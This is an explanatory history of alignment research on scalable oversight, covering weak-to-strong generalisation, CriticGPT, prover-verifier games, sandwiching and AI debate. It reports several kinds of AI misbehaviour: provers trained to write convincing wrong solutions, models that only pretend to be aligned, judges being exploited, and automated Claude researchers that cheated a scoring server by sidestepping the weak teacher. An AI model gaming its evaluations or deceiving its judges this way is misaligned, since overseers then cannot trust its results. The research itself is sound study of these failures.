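In July 2023, OpenAI formed a team led by Leike and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) by mid-2027. OpenAI warned in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and that current alignment techniques would not work for it. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher at roughly human level, then use vast amounts of computation to scale up its work.

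Aligning that first researcher would take three kinds of work:

- Training it on tasks that people find hard to judge. AI systems would help with the evaluation, and the team would study how a model behaves on tasks that nobody can supervise at all.
- Checking the trained model with automated searches for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in its internal workings.
- Deliberately training misaligned models to see whether those checks would catch them.

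OpenAI promised its superalignment programme 20% of "the compute we've secured to date", spread over four years. This was a fixed amount, so if OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold in that time, it would be 2% of the new total. The company also set a demanding standard for success, which was to convince other researchers in machine learning and safety that the problem was solved.

The team later listed some of the plan's assumptions in an appendix to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023). One was that a language model fresh from its initial training would be capable but have no hidden long-term aims. Others were that the first models able to automate alignment research would be only moderately better than people, and that there would be enough time between those models and superintelligence to finish that research. Burns and colleagues did not think these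 assumptions were safe by default, and said researchers should test them or prepare for them to be wrong.

### Anthropic's plan for easy and hard scenarios

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published four months before the superalignment announcement, starts from uncertainty about how hard alignment is. It describes three possibilities:

- In an optimistic scenario, human feedback and Constitutional AI are already largely sufficient. The main dangers are then misuse and social disruption, and Anthropic might shift effort towards policy.
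- In an intermediate scenario, catastrophe is possible but avoidable with a great deal of work. If the problem is on the easier side, improving methods like Constitutional AI may be enough. If it is on the harder side, interpretability looks like the best bet.
- In a pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system much more capable than people. Anthropic would then gather evidence of this and try to persuade the world not to build one.

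The best and worst cases may look the same for a long time, because a model that is only pretending to be aligned could pass the same tests as one that is. Anthropic thought that telling them apart would be nearly impossible with other methods and "merely very difficult" with interpretability, so it made what it called a big, risky bet on working out the computations inside neural networks. It hoped researchers would one day be able to audit a model as programmers review code.

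Anthropic also thought that scalable oversight might be the most promising way to train systems that exceed human abilities. Its projects included extensions of Constitutional AI, help for human supervisors, and debates between AI systems. A related idea, process-oriented learning, rewards a model for steps that an expert understands and approves, whatever the final result. A model asked to raise a company's profits would get no reward for a method that worked but that nobody could understand. Amplification also relies on people overseeing small steps, though Anthropic did not make the comparison.

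Anthropic planned to train traits such as deception into models too small to do harm, so that it could study dangerous behaviour early and measure how those traits changed with model size. Most of its other safety research needed large models. It argued that debate and Constitutional AI work only on models above a certain size, and that some of the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human level. It accepted that building such models could speed up a dangerous race. It had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and at first used it for safety research instead of releasing it.

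### Debate, amplification and ELK in the two agendas

| | OpenAI, August 2022 | Anthropic, March 2023 | OpenAI, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Named as a method to use | Named as past and current work | Not named, but fits under scalable oversight |
| Iterated amplification | Named as a method to use | Not named | Not named, but fits under scalable oversight |
| ELK | Not named | Not named; work on honesty and interpretability comes closest | Not named; work on generalisation comes closest |
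| Interpretability | An admitted gap | A central bet | One of the checks on a trained model |
| Deliberately misaligned models | Not mentioned | Yes, if too small to do harm | Yes, to test the checks |
| AI that does alignment research | The third part of the plan | A benefit of alignment work | The main goal |

By the middle of 2023 the companies were planning to work on most of the same topics. Both preferred experiments on real models to pure theory, which left little room for ARC's approach. They differed more in how they organised the work. OpenAI had one target and a deadline, while Anthropic wrote that it had "little attachment" to its plans and treated them as short-term bets. In July 2023, debate was in Anthropic's current published plans but not in OpenAI's latest announcement. Public agendas are weak evidence of a company's real priorities, though, because they don't show how many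 people worked on each topic.

### Weak teachers and strong students

The superalignment team had no superhuman model to experiment on. In December 2023 Burns and colleagues, who included Leike, Sutskever and Wu, proposed a substitute in which a small model plays the part of the human supervisor and a large one plays the part of the superhuman AI. For each task they did the following:

1. They trained a small model on correct answers, then had it label new examples. Some of its labels were wrong.
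2. They trained a large model on those labels, mistakes included.
3. For comparison, they trained the same large model on correct labels. Its score was the ceiling, or what the model could do with perfect supervision.

They then calculated the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 70%, and the ceiling is 80%. The student has recovered 10 of a possible 20 points, so the PGR is 0.5. A student that copied its teacher would score 0.

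A student model can outperform its teacher because it may already be able to do the task. A large model that has read millions of reviews probably has some internal representation of whether a review is favourable. Training on the labels only has to bring out that representation rather than one of the many others the model has. The student also does better if the teacher's mistakes follow no pattern. If a teacher gets 30% of the labels wrong at random, no rule can predict which ones, and the rule that fits the labels best is still the correct one. But if the teacher always fails on long questions, the student can learn to fail on them as well.

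Burns and colleagues used models related to GPT-4. Training the largest took about ten million times as much computation as training the smallest. The student model outperformed its teacher in nearly every case, but the size of the gain depended heavily on the task.

| Task | Gap recovered with weak labels alone | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions, on topics such as ethics and common sense | More than 20% even with very weak teachers, and often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding confidence, which raised recovery from about 25% to nearly 80% when the smallest model taught the largest |
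| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the smallest teachers, but sometimes above 40% when teacher and student were close in size | Teaching through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Extra training on the text of the answers, which added roughly 10–20% |

The confidence method adds a term to the training objective that reinforces the student's own predictions, even when they differ from the teacher's labels. If the student gives a statement a fairly high probability of being true and the teacher labels it false, ordinary training pushes the student towards "false", while the extra term pushes it back towards "true". This helped most when the student was much larger than the teacher, and slightly worsened results when they were close in size.

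The chess method, in which a small model teaches a slightly larger one, which then teaches a still larger one, resembles the repeated rounds of amplification. It worked because chess students learned well from teachers near their own size and badly from much smaller ones. The method helped only a little on the language questions and not at all on the ChatGPT comparisons.

The ChatGPT comparisons matter most because RLHF depends on a model that predicts people's preferences. The poor result there led Burns and colleagues to conclude that human feedback alone would probably work badly for superhuman models. None of their improvements worked on every task, and they did not recommend using them yet.

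### ELK as a question of generalisation

Weak-to-strong generalisation makes ARC's problem measurable. A student that answers correctly where its teacher is wrong is like ARC's direct translator, while one that copies the teacher's mistakes is like the human simulator. Burns and colleagues therefore called the set-up a general way to study ELK and honesty by experiment.

The two groups also had different standards of success. ARC rejected a method if it could think of one coherent case where the method failed. The PGR is an average, so a student that recovers 80% of the gap might still get the answer wrong in exactly the cases where someone has deceived its teacher.

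The students in the experiments often imitated their teachers. If a teacher is right 60% of the time, a student that was always right would agree with it 60% of the time. The actual students usually agreed with their teachers noticeably more often than the teachers were right, so they must have copied some errors. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it learned the teacher's mistakes. On the language questions, stopping training at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding that moment requires the correct answers.

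More encouragingly, larger student models copied fewer of their teachers' errors than smaller ones did. However, Burns and colleagues suspected this would not hold when people supervise superhuman models. The student models had never learned to imitate small language models, whereas future systems will have read vast amounts of human writing and should be very good at predicting what a person would say.

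They tested an extreme version of this worry by adding to every question a sentence that gave the teacher's opinion of the answer, so the student could easily copy its teacher. Average recovery fell from around 20% to 0.2%, and with the confidence method from around 80% to about 5%. This strongly supports ARC's concern that training will favour a simulator if one is easy to learn. The effect in practice may be smaller, because predicting what people believe is harder than reading an opinion printed next to the question, although models get better at such predictions as they improve.

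Another reason to discount the good results was that the student models had probably seen many of the tasks before, at least indirectly, in text written by people who knew the answers. A superhuman model's most important knowledge may not appear in any human text, and could be harder to draw out. To test this on a small scale, the team used AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, to teach a newer model that had learned from images without labels. The student still became much more accurate than its teacher.

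Another experiment used simple classifiers, trained on correct answers, to read the students' internal activity. These classifiers were right 72% of the time before a student had trained on its weak teacher's labels and 78% afterwards, compared with 82% for a model fully trained on correct answers. Flawed supervision had therefore made the truth easier to find inside the model. The classifiers still needed correct answers to find it, a requirement Burns had tried to avoid in his earlier work on latent knowledge.

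Later theory agrees with much of this. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on how much a student can improve, which depend on the teacher's accuracy and calibration (how well its confidence matches how often it is right). The paper also warns against training the student on weak labels for too long.

### The end of the Superalignment team

The Superalignment team disbanded in May 2024, ten months after OpenAI announced it. That month, Fortune (2024) cited half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team's work who said it had never received the promised 20% of compute. The promise was hard for outsiders to check because the announcement gave no schedule and committed the compute to aligning superintelligence, a problem OpenAI expected many teams to work on.

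Papers on two of the team's oversight projects came out in the following two months. Both list Leike as an author who did the work while at OpenAI. He had left before they came out, and he later continued his research at Anthropic.

### CriticGPT

CriticGPT is a version of GPT-4 that looks for mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues took the idea from OpenAI's self-critiquing models but used a larger model, reinforcement learning and real programming requests. Maja Trębacz, one of the lead authors, had worked on DeepMind's GopherCite.

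The critic reads a question and ChatGPT's answer, quotes the parts it objects to and explains what is wrong with them. Most of its training went like this:

1. A contractor adds a subtle bug to ChatGPT's code and describes it, as if they had found it while reviewing someone else's work.
2. The contractor checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
3. Critics write several reviews of the altered code, and the contractor ranks them.
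4. A reward model learns to predict the rankings, and the critic trains to raise its score.

The planted bugs make the reviews easier to judge. Someone reading a review of unfamiliar code may not know whether an obscure complaint is correct or whether the reviewer has missed something worse. A contractor who planted the bug can see at once which reviews found it. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse.

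For comparison, the team asked contractors with a median of five years' Python experience to review code, which took them about 50 minutes per review. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs. Contractors who compared the reviews without knowing who had written them preferred CriticGPT's more than 80% of the time. McAleese and colleagues estimated that a model without CriticGPT's special training would need about 30 times as much initial training to catch as many bugs.

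The advantage was smaller for mistakes ChatGPT had made by itself. According to the paper, contractors preferred the model's reviews of such code to human reviews in 63% of cases. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) gives the same figure for a comparison between CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT, so it is not clear which comparison the number describes.

CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. A review with more complaints is more likely to include the real problem, but also more likely to include a false one. The researchers managed this trade-off by having the model produce 28 possible reviews and picking the one with the highest value of

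reward model's score + c × number of passages criticised

A larger c gives a longer review that catches more bugs but also raises more false alarms. The researchers did not know which balance would be best for training ChatGPT. Contractors who were given the critic's review as a draft often deleted some of its comments, and their finished reviews were about as thorough as the critic's own, with fewer invented bugs.

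The critic was also useful outside programming. The team ran it on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". Where it found fault, a second contractor who saw its review agreed in 24% of cases that the answer had a serious problem. Without a review, second contractors found a serious problem in only 6% of the "flawless" answers. The 24% covers only answers the critic had already flagged, so the difference between the two figures does not directly measure how much the reviews helped.

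McAleese and colleagues did not test whether better reviews lead to a better ChatGPT, because training models both ways would have been too expensive. They warned that a critic could give all the contractors the same new bias. The programs were short, and most bugs were each confined to one place, whereas a serious fault in real software may be spread over many files. The critic had no opponent, so contractors had to notice its false criticisms alone, whereas in a debate the system that wrote the code could answer them. The researchers thought a single review might be much weaker than methods with several exchanges, such as consultancy or debate, which can explain a problem to the person judging. They described their method as only the first step of recursive reward modelling. OpenAI said it was beginning to use similar critics with its human trainers.

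### Prover-verifier games

A critic helps people check an answer after a model has written it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* whether a model could learn to write answers that are easier to check.

The researchers first showed that ordinary training can make a model's solutions harder for people to check. They gave a model primary-school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. It became very accurate, but it started solving each problem in several ways at once, and its solutions eventually became almost unreadable. Contractors with 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and made more mistakes.

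The remedy was a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. The prover plays two roles. When it is "helpful", it has to write correct solutions that convince the verifier. When it is "sneaky", it has to write wrong ones that convince the verifier. Each round has three steps:

1. A new verifier trains to give correct solutions higher scores than incorrect ones.
2. The prover trains in both roles against this verifier.
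3. The prover's new solutions, including its most successful deceptions, go into the training data for the next verifier.

Let v be the verifier's score for a solution, minus its average score for the prover's other attempts at the same problem in the same role. The prover's reward is

- v, if v is above zero and the solution suits the role
- −v, if v is above zero and the solution does not suit the role
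- −1, if v is zero or less

When the helpful prover's solution scores 0.5 above average, the prover gains 0.5 if the solution is correct and loses 0.5 if it is wrong, so its most convincing mistakes receive the largest penalties. A version of the reward that put correctness ahead of persuasion worked less well. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that with this version the two roles had drifted into different writing styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

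Over successive rounds, the verifiers became harder to fool, and the sneaky solutions changed from obvious nonsense to plausible work with a single, subtle error. Contractors judged the helpful solutions more quickly and accurately as training continued, although the prover was trained only to convince a small model. By the end, its helpful solutions were as easy to check as those it wrote before training, and far more often correct. They were still less accurate than those of the model trained only for correctness, a loss the researchers called a "legibility tax".

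A verifier built with a thousandth of the prover's computation worked well. Training became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, perhaps because such a weak model could not check the solutions at all. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool, possibly because the prover could predict its mistakes too easily.

As in debate, one side of the game argues for the truth and the other argues against it. But the verifier sees only one solution at a time, so the helpful prover can't expose the sneaky prover's error. Kirchner and colleagues thought this made the game closer to consultancy, the baseline in DeepMind's debate experiments. However, their verifier was at a disadvantage because it was less capable, not because someone had hidden a text from it. DeepMind's results for debate were mixed in this harder case.

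The researchers also used known answers to every problem to train both the prover and the verifier, an advantage that real oversight would lack. They left tasks without known answers for later work. The evidence that sneaky solutions became harder for people to judge is weak, because it comes from a pilot study that the researchers considered flawed.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* proposes to avoid the loss of accuracy by training one model, the solver, only to get the right answer and having a second, the translator, rewrite the solution in a form that a weaker system can check. Kirchner and colleagues had suggested a similar separation. The rewritten solution may show that an answer is correct without showing how the solver reached it. That would not be enough for ELK, because a person guarding the diamond also needs to learn things the model knows and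 has left out.

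## Debate and related methods at Anthropic from 2022

Debate reached Anthropic mainly through Samuel Bowman, a New York University (NYU) researcher who published experiments on it in April 2022 and led an Anthropic project on scalable oversight the same year. Ethan Perez, who had worked with Irving on red teaming at DeepMind, took part in studies at both NYU and Anthropic. Jan Leike brought weak-to-strong generalisation and the plan to automate alignment research to Anthropic in 2024. None of the three had left OpenAI with Anthropic's founders.

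### Sandwiching

Researchers want scalable oversight for AI systems that outperform people, but in 2022 they had no such system to test it on. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, adopted a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed the year before. The model's ability lies between that of two groups of people:

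1. The researchers choose a task that the model could do better than ordinary people but worse than experts.
2. Non-experts try to get reliable results from the model, without consulting experts or anything experts have written.
3. When the non-experts think they have succeeded, experts grade the results.
4. If the results are poor, the researchers change the oversight method and start again.

Cotra's example was medical advice. A language model has read more medical research than any doctor, along with a great deal of outdated or mistaken advice. In the example, people who aren't doctors have to get only the good advice out of the model, although they can't tell good from bad themselves. Everyone would be in that position with a superhuman system, but in this case a doctor can check the results afterwards. If a method kept working at the first attempt on many such tasks, people would have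 some reason to trust it where no expert can check.

Bowman and colleagues simplified the design for their first experiment. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and answer keys replaced the experts. One group answered exam questions from MMLU, which range from high-school to professional subjects. The other answered questions from QuALITY about short stories of roughly 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. The model, which had 52 billion parameters and which Anthropic had trained to be helpful, could read the whole story.

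| Correct answers | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, votes weighted by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model scored about ten points higher than the model alone, and outscored people working alone by even more. The participants had worked out how to question an unreliable source. They asked for specific facts before asking for an answer, and asked whether each option was true or false separately, clearing the conversation between questions. For the stories, they asked for quotations and checked them against the text.

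These figures probably overstate how well the method would work in real use. The researchers showed participants the right answer after every question, which nobody could do with a superhuman system. They also excluded one of the five participants in each group, because those two scored 84% and 89% without help, which already beat the model. Even at the highest confidence the scoring allowed, 19% of the group's answers to exam questions were wrong.

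Bowman and colleagues presented chatting with a model as a simple baseline and listed debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling among the methods to test in the same way. They also cited ARC's report on ELK in warning that a model may contain much more information than it gives when simply asked.

### Two failures with reading questions

Bowman's group at NYU had already tried debate on QuALITY, without success. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, paid writers to argue for a right and a wrong answer to each question, with up to three quotations in support. Judges had 90 seconds to look at the story and this material. The quotations made judges more accurate, but the arguments did not improve accuracy further. A quarter of the judges who answered a later survey said they mistrusted the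 arguments.

The writers had worked separately and never replied to each other, so the researchers suspected that debate needed more than one turn. Parrish, Trivedi and most of the same team tested this in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). They gave judges five minutes and added a rebuttal of each argument. Judges who saw only the story and the quotations chose the right answer 74.8% of the time, compared with 72.2% for those who also read the arguments and rebuttals. The difference was not statistically significant, and it almost disappeared when the researchers rewarded judges more for admitting that they were unsure.

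### A looser form of debate

In 2023 Bowman and Tamera Lanham, both at Anthropic, drafted an agenda for further work with NYU. In the slides *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman described debate between AI systems as their primary approach to scalable oversight. They aimed to use language models to answer factual questions that no human could otherwise answer. The agenda kept the 2018 proposal's contest between AI systems but changed most of its rules.

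| | 2018 proposal | 2023 agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Each debater chooses one, and both may choose the same | The researchers fix two answers and assign one to each debater |
| Form | Short statements that follow one path through the possible arguments | A free conversation, which the judge considers as a whole |
| Judge's role | Picks a winner at the end | Can ask questions, and can leave the debate undecided |
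| Judge's training | A model learns to predict human verdicts | The judge practises on questions with known answers |

With fixed answers, researchers know that exactly one debater is right, so they can measure how often judges pick the right answer. The disadvantage is that one debater always has to argue for a wrong answer.

The option of leaving a debate undecided was a response to obfuscated arguments. But the 2018 proposal got much of its power from treating an opponent's failure to refute a claim as evidence for it. A judge who demands a full justification can't do this, so the objection Barnes later made to prover-estimator debate could also be made against this option.

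### Debates between people

NYU's next study used better debaters. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, recruited 19 people, 12 of them undergraduates on the university's debating team. Two debaters read a story from QuALITY, and the judge saw only the passages they quoted. A computer program marked genuine quotations so that the judge could trust them. Judges could question the debaters and decide when to stop, and they gave a probability for each answer. Their score was

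log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability they gave to the right answer and t is the number of extra rounds they asked for. A judge who was 80% sure of the right answer after two extra rounds scored −0.42. One who was 99% sure of the wrong answer scored about −6.6 before any deduction for length, so confident mistakes were expensive.

For comparison, some judges questioned a single consultant, who defended the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about two thirds as long. Debate did better because a debater could supply what the opponent had left out, even though consultants quoted more of the story in each round. In about half of the mistaken consultancies, the judge failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

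Judges were still overconfident after a debate. When they gave an answer a probability of at least 95%, they were right 88% of the time. Their average score was −0.89, only a little better than the −1 they would have got by stopping immediately and giving each answer a probability of 50%.

Michael and colleagues also used GPT-4 as the debaters and consultants. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy, not a measurable difference. GPT-4 often repeated quotations it had already used, and it was bad at lying. When a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, judges still got the right one 87% of the time, compared with 60% for a human consultant, so they had less need of an opposing debater to expose the lie.

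Obfuscated arguments were not a significant problem in these debates, unlike in OpenAI's physics experiments. This may be due more to the questions than to the new rules. Debaters could usually settle a question about a story with a few quotations, and on average they revealed only 3.5% of the text.

### Training Claude 2 to debate

At Anthropic, Ansh Radhakrishnan ran debate experiments with language models in place of people and published the results in autumn 2023. In earlier attempts at the company, the models had ignored their opponents and become incoherent after several rounds, so Radhakrishnan had each debater write one long argument without seeing the other side's. The debaters and the judge were all versions of Claude 2. He trained them on 1,586 questions from QuALITY and kept another 500 for testing.

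One model wrote the arguments for both answers, A and B. The main part of its reward for the argument in favour of A was

reward = ℓ_A − ℓ_B

ℓ_A and ℓ_B are the judge's internal scores for the two answers, and their difference shows how strongly the judge favours A. If the judge gives A a probability of 80%, the argument for A gets a reward of ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.4, and the argument for B gets about −1.4. The judge meanwhile learned to predict the right answers. At first a preference model also scored the arguments, but training worked about as well without it.

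After 50 steps of training, the judge's accuracy on the test questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A second judge, trained on the same questions without seeing any arguments, stayed at about 67%. Bowman estimated that the debaters improved by about 100 Elo points, which on the usual chess scale means the trained debater would beat the untrained one about 64% of the time.

This showed that models could be trained to debate in practice, but the gain in accuracy may not have come from better arguments, because the judge was being trained too. Radhakrishnan found no strong link between the debaters' skill and the judge's accuracy. Accuracy fell sharply when one debater was much stronger than the other, which is a reason to use two copies of the same model as debaters.

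Radhakrishnan thought the results were promising enough for Anthropic to continue, and that the most important next step was to try more tasks. Bowman also wanted harder tasks. NYU had built GPQA, a set of science questions so specialised that people trained in other sciences struggle with them even when they can search the web. GPT-4 with a search tool answered 39% correctly. Bowman expected that full demonstrations of debate on these questions would have to wait for better models.

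### When debaters become more persuasive

Debate can only work on future systems if it does not fail as the debaters get better at persuading people. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with stories from QuALITY. The team came from University College London, Anthropic and other organisations, and included Bowman, Perez and Radhakrishnan. To make the debaters more persuasive without training them, the team had one model write up to 16 versions of each argument and a second model, which had not read the story, pick the most convincing one. The debates ran for three rounds and used the same kind of verified quotations as the earlier work.

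| Correct answers | Model as judge | Person as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Judge sees only the question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

More persuasive debaters made the model judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. Persuasive skill helped debaters more when they argued for the right answer, as Irving and his colleagues had hoped in 2018. A consultant has no opponent, so selecting for the most convincing arguments also selects for the most effective deception. Khan and colleagues called their result weak evidence that debate leads to the truth when both sides argue as well as possible.

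People judged the debates more accurately than models did, and were more often right when they were confident. They were at least 75% sure of their answers to 65% of the questions, and 94% of those answers were right. People usually got a debate wrong because the honest debater had chosen poor quotations, so better debaters might raise accuracy further.

The experiment depended heavily on the verified quotations. Without them, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge would be unable to tell. The models had also been trained with RLHF, which probably made them more likely to be honest. Khan and colleagues did not know whether debate would work with deceptive models.

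### Why the later studies succeeded

Michael and colleagues pointed to three changes since NYU's failures. Debates could go on until the judge had heard enough, judges could ask questions, and judges could no longer look at the story themselves.

Later results suggest that the last change mattered most. Khan and colleagues found that judges who could ask questions were no more accurate than those who couldn't. Radhakrishnan's debaters helped the judge without replying to each other. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), judges did equally well after one turn and after two. The judges in the first NYU studies could look for evidence in the story, so the arguments added little, while the later judges had only the arguments to rely on.

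The self-play study also separates the benefit of hearing both sides from the benefit of letting them respond to each other. In its "double consultancy" setup, the judge hears a consultant for each answer, but the consultants don't respond to each other.

| Correct answers | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| One consultant | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| A consultant for each answer | 82.2% | 62.0% |
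| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |

On the easier questions, hearing both sides accounted for nearly all of debate's advantage over a single consultant. On the harder ones, the debaters' replies accounted for about four points of debate's nine-point advantage. This is encouraging for debate because people need help with harder questions, but the gain is modest.

In all of these studies, the judge was at a disadvantage because they had less information than the debaters, not because they were less able. DeepMind's experiments also found the clearest benefit from debate when the judge had less information, and mixed results elsewhere. The work at NYU and Anthropic therefore showed that debate can help a judge who hasn't read the material, but not that it can help someone who has read it and can't follow it.

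### Leike brings OpenAI's programme

Jan Leike joined Anthropic in May 2024, the month OpenAI's Superalignment team broke up. According to Data Phoenix's *Jan Leike joined Anthropic as an alignment team lead*, he was to lead a team working on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalisation and automated alignment research. He would report to Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, and the company's existing scalable oversight researchers would report to Leike.

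These were the central subjects of the team Leike had left. He already had some contact with Anthropic's work on debate, since Radhakrishnan had thanked him and Irving for their help in 2023. Leike later described his team's main task as working out how to align an automated alignment researcher, which had also been the goal of OpenAI's programme. He added work on making models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training.

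### Training on a model's own labels

A model's human teachers may know less than it does, so one way to draw out its knowledge is to do without their labels altogether. Wen and colleagues developed a method for this, called internal coherence maximisation, in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025). The version for large datasets works as follows:

1. A model labels a set of examples, for instance by marking solutions to mathematics problems as right or wrong.
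2. A program removes contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem that the model has both marked as right. It keeps the consistent labels that the model considers most probable.
3. The program divides the examples into groups. For each group, a copy of the model trains on the labels of all the other groups and then labels this group again.
4. The program removes any new contradictions and combines the labels.
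5. The model trains on the combined labels, and steps 3 to 5 repeat.

The third step favours labels that can be predicted from the others. If most labels fit a shared idea of what makes a solution correct, a copy trained on them will tend to change the few that don't. Burns and his colleagues also relied on consistency in their 2022 search for truth inside language models, but they checked only whether the answers to a question and its opposite were consistent. This method also requires the labels for different questions to help predict one another.

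*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports that the method has matched ordinary training on correct labels, and gives a theory of when it should work, which is that the model's knowledge from its initial training has to be a good approximation of the truth. The paper treats debate as a related way of making a model's answers cohere and lists it among the methods that have matched training on correct labels. Khan and colleagues found a weaker result for debate, with model judges reaching 76% accuracy, compared with 92.5% for a model that could read the story.

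Coherence alone does not solve ELK, because a set of labels based on what most people believe could be as coherent as one based on the truth.

### Automated alignment researchers

In 2022, OpenAI hoped that AI systems would eventually do alignment research themselves. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes how Anthropic's fellowship programme tested this idea on weak-to-strong generalisation. The researchers gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a place to run code, a shared forum and a server that scored their ideas. The server scored each idea by the performance gap recovered, the measure from OpenAI's 2023 study, on which 1 is the best possible result.

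Two human researchers spent seven days improving four existing methods and reached 0.23. The copies of Claude reached 0.97 after five more days and a combined 800 hours of work, which cost about $18,000. They did best when each started from a different, vague suggestion. Without those suggestions, they soon settled on similar ideas. They also did worse when given a fixed sequence of steps.

The strong and weak models in this experiment were both small. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, tasks that Claude had not used to develop it. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on programming. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its normal training system, it produced no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic warned that automated researchers tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they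 are given.

Some of them also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. Another ran programs through tests to find out whether they worked, instead of having the strong model judge them. The human researchers caught and disqualified these entries. They could do this because they still understood what the systems were doing, but Anthropic expects such understanding to become harder.

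In August 2026 another study from the fellowship programme, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, moved from this artificial problem to faults in models' behaviour. Automated researchers proposed training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and weakness against jailbreaks. Their best methods reduced the failures significantly while largely preserving the models' general abilities. The improvement carried over to a test the automated researchers had not worked on, to longer conversations, and to models up to 4.7 times as large.

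For comparison, 28 experienced human researchers had up to eight hours each to devise methods for the same tests. Their methods did worse than the best automated ones, and the automated researchers did no better when they started from human ideas. But the humans had only one attempt, so the result does not show how they would have done with time to run experiments and revise.

The word "well-characterized" in the title is important because public tests already existed for the failures in this study, so the automated researchers had a score to improve. The harder parts of alignment have no such score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research on these parts could contain systematic mistakes that neither people nor AI systems notice, even if no system is trying to sabotage the work. Developers would then wrongly believe they had aligned the next model.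 This resembles the problem of obfuscated arguments in debate.

### What the large companies now have in common

By June 2026, Irving thought OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were all relying on much the same methods. He told 80,000 Hours that his rough guess was "character training", some version of scalable oversight, and a lot of monitoring. Character training tries to give a model good general dispositions. Monitoring, which can include looking inside the models, is meant to catch bad behaviour that training missed.

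Irving thought this could work but saw no strong argument that it would. He said obfuscated arguments are a danger for any form of scalable oversight, including Constitutional AI and amplification. He also compared weak supervision to training a Go program against an opponent that never improves. The program learns tricks that beat that opponent, then loses badly to a stronger player. Similarly, a model that trains long enough against a judge with fixed abilities may learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

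He believed that the companies had been training their models on AI critiques of the models' work since OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that reasons at length before answering. He did not know for certain, and he had not been at any of the companies in that period. Such critiques count as debate only if another system has a reason to answer them.

Anthropic has not published evidence that it used debate to train any model it released. Radhakrishnan's debaters were experimental versions of Claude 2 trained to argue about short stories, and Khan and colleagues used existing models without training them further. Constitutional AI, the method Anthropic has described for training its assistants on AI feedback, does not use debate.

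## Explanations for the division, tested against the record

Anthropic took up debate in 2022, so it never rejected the method outright. But in roughly its first year, the company published no experiments on debate, amplification or ELK, even though one of its founders had co-written the papers that introduced the first two. No founder is known to have publicly explained why.

Five explanations fit at least part of the record. Two are based on who led each line of research and on the order of events. The other three are that Anthropic's founders trusted good behaviour to carry over to stronger models, that theoretical research does badly in companies that build models, and that the models of 2021 were too weak to debate.

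### What the founders said about their plans

The fullest early account is *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, a Future of Life Institute podcast interview from March 2022. Dario Amodei said that he and six colleagues had been making a "focused bet" inside OpenAI on scaling models up and making them safe, and that they wanted an organisation that would make all its decisions with that bet in mind. He described the seven as more empirically minded than people who come to the subject from philosophy or theory.

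This account doesn't exclude debate or amplification. Amodei said that everything related to aligning AI was in scope. He mentioned both methods in passing, when he described how Anthropic would search for ways to make supposedly safe models misbehave. He also gave an argument for using several different methods at once. Suppose one method catches 90% of a model's bad behaviour. A second method that resembles it may catch the same 90% and add nothing. If the second method's failures have no connection with the first's, the share that escapes both is

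0.1 × 0.1 = 1%

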